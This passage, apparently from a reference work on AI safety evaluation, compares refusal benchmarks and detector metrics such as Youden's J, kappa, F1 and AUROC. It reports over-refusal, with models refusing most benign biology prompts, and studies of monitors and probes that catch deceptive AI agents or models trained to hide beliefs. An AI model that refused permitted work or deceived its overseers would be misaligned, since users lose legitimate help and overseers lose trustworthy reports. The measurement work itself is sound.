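The should-refuse labels are much harder to dispute, but there are only 15 such prompts. Three AI judges labelled the answers to the main prompts, whereas a simple program checked the first 600 characters of each should-refuse answer for strong refusal phrases. Weidener and colleagues compared the two methods on 150 main-benchmark responses and found 97.3% agreement, with a kappa of 0.94. In all four disagreements, the program had missed a hedged refusal.

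That sample contained no answers to should-refuse prompts, where the program might do worse. GPT-5.4 Mini refused 42% of the dual-use prompts but apparently only 11% of the blatantly harmful ones. About a third of its dual-use refusals were indirect, meaning it deflected the request or answered a modified version. A search for refusal phrases could easily miss such answers, so the model's should-refuse score may be too low.

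### Five models under each score

The next table covers 75 should-refuse trials and 235 benign trials per model. Weidener and colleagues report only J. The other scores are this reference's calculations, using benign counts inferred from the paper's rounded percentages. The public table rounds to whole percentages, which would change these scores by at most 0.03.

| Model | Should-refuse refused (of 75) | Benign refused (of 235) | TPR | J | Kappa | H | Standardised lift |
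|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 75 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GLM-5 | 55 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75 | 76 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 36 | 6 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 75 | 215 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

H and standardised lift barely distinguish Grok, which made 7 errors in 310 trials, from Kimi, which made 215. GLM-5 is close behind them at 0.98, although it answered 27% of the should-refuse trials. This happens because both scores have the weakness described earlier of reaching 1 when a model makes either no misses or no false alarms.

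Eleven of the 19 models in the panel get exactly 1 on both scores, so neither score helps choose among them. Seven of the 11 refused every should-refuse prompt. The other four never refused a benign prompt, but two of them, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.2, each refused only one of 75 should-refuse trials.

Qwen3 Next scores slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.6 on kappa but well below it on J. Sonnet made 76 errors, all refusals of benign prompts (false alarms). Qwen made 45, of which 39 were answers to should-refuse prompts (misses) and 6 were false alarms. Qwen therefore has 39 more misses and 70 fewer false alarms, so it scores higher only if a miss counts less than 1.8 times as much as a false alarm. On this test, a miss counts 1.7 times as much in kappa when kappa is about 0.5. In J it counts 3.1 times as much, because there are 3.1 benign trials for every should-refuse trial.

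The ranking by J looks better here, since these misses are answers to people openly asking how to make something more dangerous. The ranking by kappa also depends on how many prompts of each kind the benchmark contains. If both models kept their refusal rates but 75% of the prompts were harmful, kappa would be 0.76 for Sonnet and 0.30 for Qwen. The ranking changes when 27% of the prompts are harmful, and the actual share is 24%. Three more should-refuse prompts would have put Sonnet first.

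Sonnet also scores higher than Qwen on F1, by 0.66 to 0.62. Correcting F1 for chance gives kappa, so here the correction reverses their order. Their phi scores are almost equal, at 0.58 for Sonnet and 0.57 for Qwen.

Kappa and J rank 14 of the 171 pairs of models differently. In all 14, kappa is higher for the model that refuses fewer prompts, as expected when most prompts are harmless. MiniMax M2.7 and Sonnet are almost tied on J, at 0.66 and 0.68, but MiniMax scores far higher on kappa, at 0.68 to 0.50. The oddest pair is Amazon Nova Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Nova refused 7 of the 75 should-refuse trials and no benign ones, while Opus refused all 75 and 180 benign ones. Nova's kappa is slightly higher, at 0.14 to 0.13, but its J is lower, at 0.09 to 0.23. A tester choosing between them would learn much more from the two refusal rates than from either score.

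Two models can be ranked without a combined score when one is better on one error rate and no worse on the other. J and kappa always agree on the order in such cases, as long as both models do better than chance. Grok refused as many should-refuse prompts as Sonnet and Kimi and far fewer benign ones, and GLM-5 did better than Qwen on both sets. Al Hasan and Biswas use this kind of comparison on OR-Bench, where Qwen-2.5-7B refused fewer benign prompts than Llama-3-8B (0.8% against 11.1%) and gave fewer unsafe answers to toxic ones (0.16% against 0.30%). The dispute over Sonnet and Qwen3 Next therefore matters only to someone who can't use Grok or GLM-5.

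### Why 75 trials are not 75 prompts

The 75 should-refuse trials are 15 prompts run five times each. Repeated runs show how consistently a model treats a prompt, but they provide little evidence about how it would treat a new one. If a model always gives the same kind of answer to the same prompt, the last four runs of each prompt add no information about new prompts.

Some models come close to this. Weidener and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 on the 141 main prompts and found 23 that only the newer version usually refused, and none that only the older version did. Between the two versions, 112 runs changed from an answer to a refusal, compared with the 115 that would have changed if all five runs of each of those prompts had switched.

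The paper's confidence intervals treat the trials as independent. For a model that refused all 75, the interval is 95.1% to 100%. If the five runs always agree, there are only 15 independent observations, and the same formula gives 79.6% to 100%. For most models, the right interval is probably between these two.

H is especially sensitive to individual responses when there are so few prompts. If Kimi had answered a single should-refuse trial, its H would have fallen from 1 to 0.80. If it had answered one should-refuse prompt in all five runs, its H would have been 0.17. Answering one such prompt in all five runs would lower Grok's H only to 0.91, because Grok refuses so few benign prompts that a guesser with its refusal rate would answer most of the harmful ones. J would fall by 0.07 for both models.

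### Resampling the prompts

A paired bootstrap is a way to estimate how much a difference between two models depends on the particular prompts in a test. On RefusalBench it would work like this:

1. Draw 15 prompts at random from the 15 should-refuse prompts, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear several times and others not at all. Draw 47 from the benign prompts in the same way.
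2. For each prompt drawn, take all five runs from both models.
3. Calculate the score for each model and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the differences. The middle 95% of them form the confidence interval.

Some prompts are harder than others for nearly every model. If both models answer the same prompts, much of that variation cancels out when the tester subtracts the scores. Keeping each prompt's five runs together prevents the calculation from treating them as five independent prompts.

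Reflection, a developer of open-weight models, uses this method to compare versions of its models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection resamples tasks 10,000 times, keeping the two models' results paired and grouping repeated attempts at the same task. The report warns that the intervals leave out systematic grading errors and differences between training runs of the same model.

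Weidener and colleagues also use a bootstrap, but they resample the five runs of each prompt, which measures how much the results vary between runs, not how much they depend on the choice of prompts. Their intervals for the dual-use J also wrongly treat the benign and dual-use results as independent. They say the two groups come from different triples, but every triple contains one prompt of each kind, so a bootstrap for this J should draw whole triples.

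Prompts can also be related in less obvious ways, such as by theme. Anthropic's four models together refused 10% of benign structure-prediction trials and 84% of benign enzyme-design trials, so a benchmark with more enzyme-design prompts would have given them a higher FPR. Marshall and colleagues found similar clustering in BioTIER's harmful prompts, where one theme accounted for 42–45% of the prompts that each of the four best models failed to refuse. If a benchmark has enough themes, the tester can resample themes instead of individual prompts, which usually gives wider intervals that better reflect the uncertainty.

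The bootstrap fails when a model makes no errors of one kind. Kimi refused all 15 should-refuse prompts, so no resample can contain a miss, and its H is 1 every time. The interval would have no width, although one wrong answer would have lowered the score to 0.80. If Kimi had missed one prompt in all five runs, and the benign results were held fixed, H would be 1 in 36% of resamples, 0.17 in 38% and negative in 26%. For a model with no misses, an interval for the TPR based on the number of prompts, like the 79.6% to 100% above, is more informative.

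### When to believe a change of rank

Two scores contradict each other only if each gives good evidence for its own ranking of two models. If the interval for the difference between the models includes 0 on either score, that score doesn't reliably distinguish them, and there is no real reversal to explain.

Kappa puts Qwen3 Next ahead of Sonnet by 0.03, which fails this test. A rough calculation from the refusal rates puts the standard error of the difference at about 0.07 if all the trials are independent, and about 0.15 if the five runs of each prompt always agree. J puts Sonnet ahead by 0.22, with nearly the same standard errors. That lead is convincing if the trials are independent, at 3.4 standard errors, but not if the runs always agree, which leaves only 15 and 47 independent prompts and a lead of 1.5 standard errors. The 0.18 lead that kappa gives MiniMax over Sonnet is similarly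 uncertain.

Sonnet's lead over Qwen is much clearer on the matched prompts, where it is 0.61 on both kappa and J. That result depends on the assumption that a model should refuse the dual-use prompts. The change between Opus 4.6 and 4.7 is harder to doubt. All 23 prompts that switched did so in the same direction, and the chance of that would be about one in four million if either direction were equally likely. Of the 23 prompts, 21 were benign, and J fell from 0.67 for Opus 4.6 to 0.23 for Opus 4.7.

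The tester should also check whether the two models keep the same order at other mixes of harmful and harmless prompts, because an order that holds only near the benchmark's own mix reflects the benchmark more than the models. This takes little extra work in a bootstrap, since each resample gives a TPR and an FPR for both models, and the tester can use those to calculate kappa at several base rates.

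Intervals of this kind do not cover changes in the test conditions, which can matter more than the choice of score. Weidener and colleagues tested 36 of the main prompts with other system prompts. Amazon Nova Pro refused none of the 36 under three of these system prompts, but refused 86.7% when told to decline anything that could plausibly help someone make a harmful biological agent. Sonnet refused fewer, 80.6%, under the same instruction.

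### Other tests with both kinds of prompt

Combining BioTIER's two success rates into J changes the order of some leading models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the prompts it should have refused and answered 76.3% of the ones it should have answered, so its J is 0.73. Grok 4.20 refused 80.2% and answered between 95% and 98%, for a J of 0.76 to 0.78. Grok therefore ranks slightly higher on J, although Sonnet would lead by 16 points on a test with only harmful prompts.

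Sonnet again ranks first on kappa, at 0.76 to about 0.66, because 73% of BioTIER's prompts are harmful. On RefusalBench, where most prompts are harmless, kappa was the score that disadvantaged Sonnet. Sonnet was cautious on both tests, and kappa favoured it on one and not the other only because the mix of prompts differed.

Grok's lead on J didn't last, either. When Marshall and colleagues ran the same prompts on Grok again in July, its refusal rate on harmful prompts had fallen to 68.0%, so its J was at most 0.68. They had run each prompt ten times in the original test, but repeated runs in one week can't show what a provider will change later.

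Stanford AIMS Lab's version of *OR-Bench* has responses from 26 models to 150 benign and 150 toxic prompts. Because the two sets are the same size, kappa and J are equal, so the dispute over which to use doesn't affect its results. The lab also publishes every response, so anyone can run a paired bootstrap. However, it grades responses by searching for refusal phrases, so an indirect refusal of a toxic prompt may count as an unsafe answer.

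*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 routine research tasks and 46 tasks with a hidden hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, which makes its J negative.

These agents would score worse than a coin toss, though not because they were deliberately refusing the wrong tasks. The routine tasks often contain alarming words such as "pathogen", while the hazards are hidden in attached files, such as the sequence of an unnamed toxin. Most refusals came from the providers' filters, which apparently reacted to the wording of the request before the agent could examine the files. The two refusal rates also rose together across the 16 combinations, with a correlation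 of 0.91. A negative J fairly describes how these systems treat disguised requests, but it doesn't measure their ability to recognise openly hazardous ones. Wintermute and colleagues also warn that the routine tasks aren't perfectly safe, so some developers may reasonably refuse a few of them.

*SSP-Bench* (2026) also found that models refusing more harmful requests refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.84 on its generated prompts, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas's audit found a correlation near zero. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98–99% for safety but answered only 78–84% of the benign prompts, which gives a J of roughly 0.76 to 0.83.

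Reflection reports that its model Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones, for a J of 0.70. For internal comparisons it combines many tests into one score, rescaling each with the formula

rescaled score = (model's score − lower reference) / (upper reference − lower reference)

The formula has the same form as a chance correction, but its two reference points are the scores of other models. A result of 0 means that the model matches the weaker reference model, not that it is guessing. The choice of reference models also affects how much weight each test gets. If the two score 80% and 82% on a safety test, a one-point gain on that test raises the rescaled score by 0.5. If they score 40% and 80%, the same gain adds only 0.025. Changing the reference models could therefore reverse the ranking of two candidates even if their answers stay the same.

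Another way to combine results is to multiply them. *RefusalBench: Generative Evaluation of Selective Refusal in Grounded Language Models* (2025), which is unrelated to Weidener and colleagues' test of the same name, has questions that a model can answer and questions that it should decline. It multiplies the F1 for deciding when to refuse by the share of correct refusals for which the model gives the right reason. A model with an F1 of 0.9 that gives the right reason 60% of the time scores 0.54, the same as a model with an F1 of 0.6 that gives the right reason 90% of the time. A tester would need the false refusal and missed refusal rates to tell these two models apart, and the benchmark also reports those separately.

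### Answers that are only partly refusals

All these scores classify each response as either a refusal or compliance, but many responses fit neither category. Weidener and colleagues call an answer partial compliance when it addresses the task but leaves out important parts and hedges. Nine of the 18 models they classify as frontier refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts but partly complied with at least 10% of them.

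| Model, on dual-use prompts | Refusal, direct or indirect | Partial answer | Full answer | No usable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.0% | 64.3% | 16.2% | 2.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 81.7% | 2.1% | 16.2% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 36.2% | 59.1% | 4.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 1.3% | 2.1% | 96.2% | 0.4% |

Gemini and Grok gave full answers about equally often. Gemini refused 17% of these prompts and Grok 82% if partial answers count as compliance, but 81% and 84% if they count as refusals. DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro have similar refusal rates (0% and 1.3%), but more than a third of DeepSeek's answers were partial.

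It is unclear how much protection a partial answer provides, because it might contain a complete protocol with a disclaimer or only general information that is safe to share. Weidener and colleagues haven't yet examined the content of these answers. They found that only 32% of the partial answers from this group of nine models gave a safety-related reason, so many may be incomplete for reasons other than caution.

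Counting partial answers as refusals also doesn't necessarily improve J, because models give partial answers to benign prompts too. On average across the panel, it raises the refusal rate from 41.8% to 55.3% on dual-use prompts and from 20.0% to 38.0% on benign ones, so J falls from 0.22 to 0.17.

Other benchmarks separate refusal from compliance differently. BioTIER counts a partial but substantive answer as compliance. Reflection counts redirecting the user as a success on a harmful request and a failure on a harmless one. HELM Safety's judges use a five-point scale, which keeps more information than the pass/fail version that Stewart and colleagues used in their audit. For the should-refuse prompts on RefusalBench, the phrase-matching program recorded only whether the model refused, so the published labels don't show how many answers were partial.

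Scoring harmful and harmless prompts together can matter more than any correction for chance. *OPIUM* (2026) tests ways of making a model refuse more by changing its internal activations. On Qwen2.5-7B, the usual method cut the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer from 32.5% to 14.1%, but it also cut full answers to benign prompts from 56.3% to 38.4%. If any response to a harmful prompt counts as a refusal unless it gives a harmful answer, and only full answers to benign prompts count as answers, Youden's J hardly changes, rising from 0.238 to 0.243.

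OPIUM's own method gave harmful answers to 27.5% of harmful prompts and full answers to 61.3% of benign ones, for a J of 0.34. Another 33% of its responses to benign prompts were safe partial answers, and counting those as answers raises J to 0.67. Reporting J both ways gives readers the range, and reporting the full counts for each class would let them choose their own scoring rule.

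## Scoring detectors when harmful cases are rare

Half the items in a detector's test set may be harmful, but in real traffic the share may be one in a hundred or one in many thousands. The same error rates then produce far more false alarms for each harmful item caught, and the detector with the best test score may no longer be the best to use.

### Carrying test results over to real traffic

At a base rate of p, correct alarms make up a share p × TPR of all items and false alarms make up a share (1 − p) × FPR. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

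precision = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

This is why the earlier system's precision, with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, fell from 90% to 8% when the base rate dropped from 50% to 1%.

The effect of the base rate is easier to see as a ratio:

correct alarms per false alarm = p/(1 − p) × TPR/FPR

If harmful items become ten times rarer, the FPR has to fall about tenfold to keep the same precision. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a defence that stops 90% of attacks and 1% of harmless interactions. Its precision is 47.6% if 1% of interactions are attacks and 8.3% if 0.1% are. Cutting the FPR from 1% to 0.1% brings precision back to 47.4%.

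*PIDS-Bench* (2026) made the same calculation for detectors of prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in text an AI system will read. When the share of injections dropped from one in ten to one in a thousand, precision fell from 89% to 7% for one detector and from 81% to 4% for another.

### When the error rates change too

The formula assumes that the mix of items changes but the distribution of scores within each class stays the same (*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, 2026). *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) compared the formula with measured results for one detector on three pools of data. In two pools, where at least 82% of items were positive, precision averaged 95.5%. In the third, where 10.5% of items were positive, precision was 18.3%, and the formula gave 17.7%. The calculation used the TPR measured on the third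 pool, which makes this a weaker test of the formula than if the TPR had come from the other pools.

Two recent evaluations of the detector Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B show how badly the assumption can fail. Both used its strict mode, which counts "controversial" items as harmful. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) reports a TPR of 94.9% and an FPR of 0.0% on user requests. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) reports an FPR of 29.3% and an F1 score that implies a TPR of about 86%. At a base rate of 1%, the *BELLS-O* rates give a precision of 100%, and the *Iris Content Guard* rates give 3%.

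Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of items. Waibl and colleagues excluded borderline content, while Ovalle and colleagues deliberately included harmless grey-area requests. The two tests also define harm differently. An operator whose users mostly ask for recipes might see an FPR close to the first figure, but one who serves toxicologists probably wouldn't. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam-style test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder one.

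The TPR can also change. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that seven monitors were 1.1 to 6.4 times as likely to catch a harmful request when the model refused it as when the model answered it. The TPR over all harmful requests therefore overstates the share of dangerous requests, those the model answers, that a monitor would stop.

An update to the underlying model can also change the rates. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated version. The FPR at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.0% to 15.1%. With an FPR of 15.1% and a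 base rate of 1 in 1,000, even a probe that caught every harmful prompt would have a precision below 1%. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts fixed the problem in all nine comparisons of the first phase, so operators should reset it after every update.

Medical researchers call changes of this kind the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, a third of which found that a test's error rates varied with how common the disease was. Where the disease was more common, tests tended to raise more false alarms among people without it. A tester should therefore measure the FPR on a sample of real traffic where possible. This is often practical because nearly all such traffic is harmless. Finding enough real harmful items to measure the TPR is much harder.

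### Two detectors at two base rates

Suppose detector A has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05, while detector B has a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.005. Both keep these rates in deployment.

| Score | A, half harmful | B, half harmful | A, 1 in 1,000 harmful | B, 1 in 1,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.90 | 0.695 | 0.90 | 0.695 |
| Kappa | 0.90 | 0.695 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| F1 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
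| H | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Precision | 95% | 99% | 2% | 12% |

Detector A has the higher J at every base rate, but it has the higher kappa only when the base rate is above about 11%. The order by H changes at almost the same point in the opposite direction, with B ahead at higher base rates. When 1 item in 1,000 is harmful, both detectors flag more items than are harmful, so H depends only on their misses, and A scores higher. On the balanced set, B flags only 35% of items, so its H depends on its false alarms and is high because B has very few.

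The choice between A and B is easier to see in counts. A million items at the lower base rate include 1,000 harmful ones.

| Detector | Harmful caught | Harmful missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | 50 | 49,950 |
| B | 700 | 300 | 4,995 |

A catches 250 more harmful items than B but raises 44,955 more false alarms, or about 180 for each extra catch. B is clearly better if the missed items are spam, but 180 unnecessary reviews may be acceptable to catch one workable plan for a biological weapon. A score therefore can't determine which detector is better unless it accounts for the harm from a missed item and the burden of a false alarm.

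### How much a miss has to cost

Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. The average cost per item is

M × p × (1 − TPR) + F × (1 − p) × FPR

A is the better choice when its average cost is lower than B's. Subtracting one cost from the other and rearranging gives

M/F > (1 − p)/p × (FPR of A − FPR of B)/(TPR of A − TPR of B)

For these detectors, at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the right-hand side is 999 × 0.045/0.25, or about 180. It drops to 18 at a base rate of 1%. On a balanced set it is 0.18, so A is better even if a false alarm is five times as bad as a miss.

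The same rule shows when neither detector is worth using. Flagging nothing has a TPR and an FPR of 0, and flagging everything has a TPR and an FPR of 1. Comparing all four options at 1 in 1,000 gives:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Less than 7 | Flag nothing |
| 7 to 180 | B |
| 180 to 19,000 | A |
| More than 19,000 | Flag everything |

J and kappa disagree about A and B because they weight misses differently. At this base rate, a miss weighs as much as 999 false alarms in J, well above 180. In kappa, it weighs as much as about 9 false alarms at B's score and 54 at A's.

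M should be the harm that an alarm prevents, minus the cost of handling the alarm. F depends on what the operator does with an alarm. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* points out that more false alarms may be justified when an alarm triggers a callback before a large bank transfer than when it blocks a routine call. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes a similar objective as a benefit times the detection rate, minus a cost times the false-alarm rate, minus the cost of running the monitor. The detection and false-alarm rates don't include the base rate, so anyone who uses that version has to build it into the benefit and the false-alarm cost.

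Few operators know M and F precisely, but a rough estimate is often enough. A team that is sure a miss is at least as bad as 1,000 false alarms should choose A, even if it can't say whether the right figure is 1,000 or 10,000. The rule also works for choosing a single detector's threshold, since lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

### What the usual scores hide

Many studies of detectors report F1, which ignores harmless items that the detector correctly passes. If a share p of the items is harmful, a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.67 on a balanced set. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) applied this formula to R-Judge, a set of 571 records of AI agents' actions, 52.7% of them unsafe. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.69, higher than five real models achieved. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can tell early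 that an AI agent is heading towards an unethical act. On this test, the small model Qwen3-0.6B scored higher than GPT-4o (0.667 against 0.613), apparently because it flagged everything, as its score was exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and 1 − FPR. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it because it doesn't depend on the base rate, and notes that it ranks systems in the same order as J. But like J, it doesn't show how often alarms will be wrong. A balanced accuracy of 0.65 could mean a TPR of 0.30 with no false alarms, or a TPR of 0.60 with an FPR of 0.30. At a base rate of 1%, precision is 100% in the first case and 2% in the second.

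Most detectors output a score, and the operator chooses the threshold. A ROC curve plots TPR against FPR at every threshold. The area under it (AUROC) is the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, so random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate or the threshold, but it mostly reflects thresholds that an operator would never use for rare events. The part of the curve with an FPR below 1% contributes at most 0.01 to the area, so a detector could catch no harmful items at those thresholds and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

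A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most positive cases when its false positive rate must be low. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified statements by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive cases at a false positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. Gao tested a probe that predicted whether an agent would carry out injected instructions. It had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to limit false positives to 5%, it caught none of the 38 positive cases.

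Reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR avoids this problem, but the result depends on the chosen limit. Even a 5% limit allows nearly 50,000 false alarms in a million items. The limit should be based on how many alarms reviewers can handle.

Testing against a low FPR limit also takes many harmless cases. To be 95% sure that a threshold keeps the FPR below a limit L, a tester needs at least log(0.05)/log(1 − L) independent harmless cases. Gao gives the result for a 5% limit as 59, and the same formula gives 299 for a 1% limit and 2,995 for a 0.1% limit. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly reports no TPR at a 1% FPR for test sets with fewer than 100 harmless cases.

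Even with enough items, a threshold may exceed its false-alarm limit on new data. Thresholds that Gao set for 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20% on the test set. The limit must also apply to the unit that matters to the operator, such as a whole conversation. If a detector checks a conversation ten times with an FPR of 5% each time, and the errors are independent, it will raise at least one alarm in about 40% of harmless conversations.

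A precision-recall curve plots precision against TPR, so it shows false alarms more directly than a ROC curve does. But precision depends on the test set's base rate p, and so does the area under the curve, which is about p for a detector that guesses at random. A curve from a balanced test set therefore makes a detector look far better than it would be at catching rare events, unless the tester uses the formula to redraw the curve at a realistic base rate.

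McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that the precision-recall area isn't always better than AUROC when one class is rare, though many researchers believe it is. They also show that the precision-recall area can unduly reward improvements in groups where positive cases are more common. *Resolving power* (2023) explains that the two areas can rank detectors differently only if the detectors' curves cross. The precision-recall area then favours the detector that does better at low FPRs. This is usually what a safety team wants, but the estimate is imprecise when the test has few harmful items.

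### Guard models that change places

Iris Content Guard is a classifier from Reflection, whose Beam model appeared in the previous section. Ovalle and colleagues compared it with seven other models on 1,479 harmful and 1,716 harmless requests. The table shows four of the results, with TPRs and kappas calculated from the published F1 scores and false-alarm counts.

| Guard model | F1 | TPR | FPR | Kappa | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 10% FPR |
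|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 88.8% | 91% | 11.6% | 0.79 | 78.6% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 87% | 8.6% | 0.79 | 46.6% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 78.4% | 86% | 29.3% | 0.56 | 43.2% | 57.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 76.5% | 65% | 4.8% | 0.62 | 66.1% | 74.9% |

Qwen3Guard has a higher F1 than GPT-OSS-Safeguard but a lower kappa. It catches about 310 more harmful requests and wrongly flags 421 more harmless ones. If 1% of requests were harmful, Qwen3Guard would be the better choice only if a miss were more than about 115 times as harmful as a false alarm. Ranking by kappa therefore seems more useful for most moderation, though perhaps not for the most serious harms.

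Iris and DeepSeek are almost tied on F1 and kappa, but when each may flag at most 5% of harmless requests, Iris's lead in the share of harmful requests caught is 32 percentage points. At a 10% limit, the lead shrinks to 1.3 points. DeepSeek does worse than GPT-OSS-Safeguard at 5% but much better at 10%. Ovalle and colleagues explain that models like DeepSeek, which reason before giving a verdict, tend to produce scores close to 0 or 1. Raising the threshold to remove a few false alarms then also removes many correct flags. DeepSeek caught more harmful requests (55.1%) at the 5% limit when it reasoned less, which fits this explanation.

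Iris may have had an advantage on this test, because Reflection built both and trained Iris on the policy that defines harm in the test. On four public sets of requests with their original labels, the small guard model Shieldstral had a slightly higher average F1 than Iris (0.819 versus 0.816).

One of those public sets, OpenAI Moderation, shows the effect of changing only the base rate. After removing items whose labels conflicted with their policy, Ovalle and colleagues had 390 harmful requests and 1,128 harmless ones. They then made a balanced version by repeating harmful requests.

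| Guard model | F1, 26% harmful | F1, 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.900 | 0.921 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.894 | 0.918 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.890 | 0.920 |
| Iris Content Guard | 0.873 | 0.936 |

Iris moves from last of these four to first, although no model changed its answers. The two F1 scores imply that Iris has a TPR of about 95% and an FPR of about 8%, compared with 87% and 2% for DeepSeek, so the pair resembles detectors A and B. At a base rate of 1%, Iris is the better choice at these thresholds only if a miss is more than roughly 70 times as bad as a false alarm. Balancing the test made Iris look better by raising the share of harmful cases, but real traffic would lower that share.

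*PreAct-Bench* has a similar reversal in ranking. Half of its 1,000 records of agents' actions lead to an unethical act. Gemma3-27B has a higher F1 than GPT-5.4, at 0.839 to 0.815, because it misses only 14% of the unethical records, against 31%. At a base rate of 8%, however, Gemma's precision is 35% and GPT-5.4's is 100%. Gemma is then better only if a miss is more than about 9.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The 8% figure is an estimate of how many user queries are malicious, which *PreAct-Bench* describes as only a stand-in for how often agents misbehave. If agents misbehave less often than that, the case for GPT-5.4 is stronger.

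A precision of 100% can also be misleading. GPT-5.4 apparently raised no false alarms on 500 ethical records, but its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 0.6%. If 1 in 1,000 cases were harmful, a rate that high would reduce its precision to about 10%.

The *BELLS-O* test of model responses contains 1,000 harmful responses and 300 harmless ones. The small general-purpose model Ministral 3B has the highest TPR, at 96.1%, but its FPR of 6.9% gives it the lowest J of the five systems in the leading group. Qwen3Guard has a TPR of 95.8% and an FPR of 0.0%. Waibl and colleagues found no significant difference between the two TPRs. Even if the 0.3-point gap were real, at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 Ministral would be the better choice only if a miss did more harm than 23,000 false alarms.

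### Detectors of lies

Deception detectors are harder to test because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. For *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and checked that the models mentioned it in their written reasoning. One of the three test sets has 78 questions about what the model is hiding and 80 control questions, another has 50 of each, and the third has 190 questions in total.

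Two probes had the same median AUROC on these models, 0.75, but different balanced accuracies. The probe that reads activations during the answer scored 0.52 (J = 0.04), while the one that reads them when the model replies to "did you lie?" scored 0.65 (J = 0.30). The researchers had set both thresholds to flag 1% of ordinary responses. At that threshold, the first probe was almost useless, even though it ranked lies above honest answers just as well as the second. A better threshold might make it useful, but finding one would require examples of the kind of lie the operator wants to catch.

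A judge model that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues warn that it did best partly because they kept only models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

Small decisions about the threshold can also change a headline result. An earlier study reported that the first kind of probe caught at least 96% of lies at an FPR of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens (short pieces of text) instead of whole responses. Correcting this lowered the TPR on one dataset from 96% to 73.2%.

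None of these test sets can show whether a lie detector would work where lies are rare. A detector that raises no false alarms on 80 honest answers could still have an FPR of 3.7%. If 1 answer in 1,000 were a lie, a detector with that FPR would raise at least 37 false alarms for every lie it caught.

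## Choosing the judge that labels the responses

Language models label most of the responses behind published pass rates, because a benchmark can produce tens of thousands of responses and careful human labelling is slow. The mistakes of the model used as a judge affect the score of every model tested. Testers choose a judge by comparing the candidates' labels with human labels on a smaller set of responses, and their choice can depend on which score they use for the comparison.

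### Checking a judge against people

*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) compares three judge models with human labels, which is a typical check. Two people independently answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response validated a delusion, about each of 64 responses to simulated users with psychosis. Their kappa was 0.80 over 448 judgements, and they settled their disagreements by discussion. Kappa against the agreed labels was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for a Qwen model and 0.56 for Kimi K2. A majority vote of the three scored 0.74, no better than Gemini alone.

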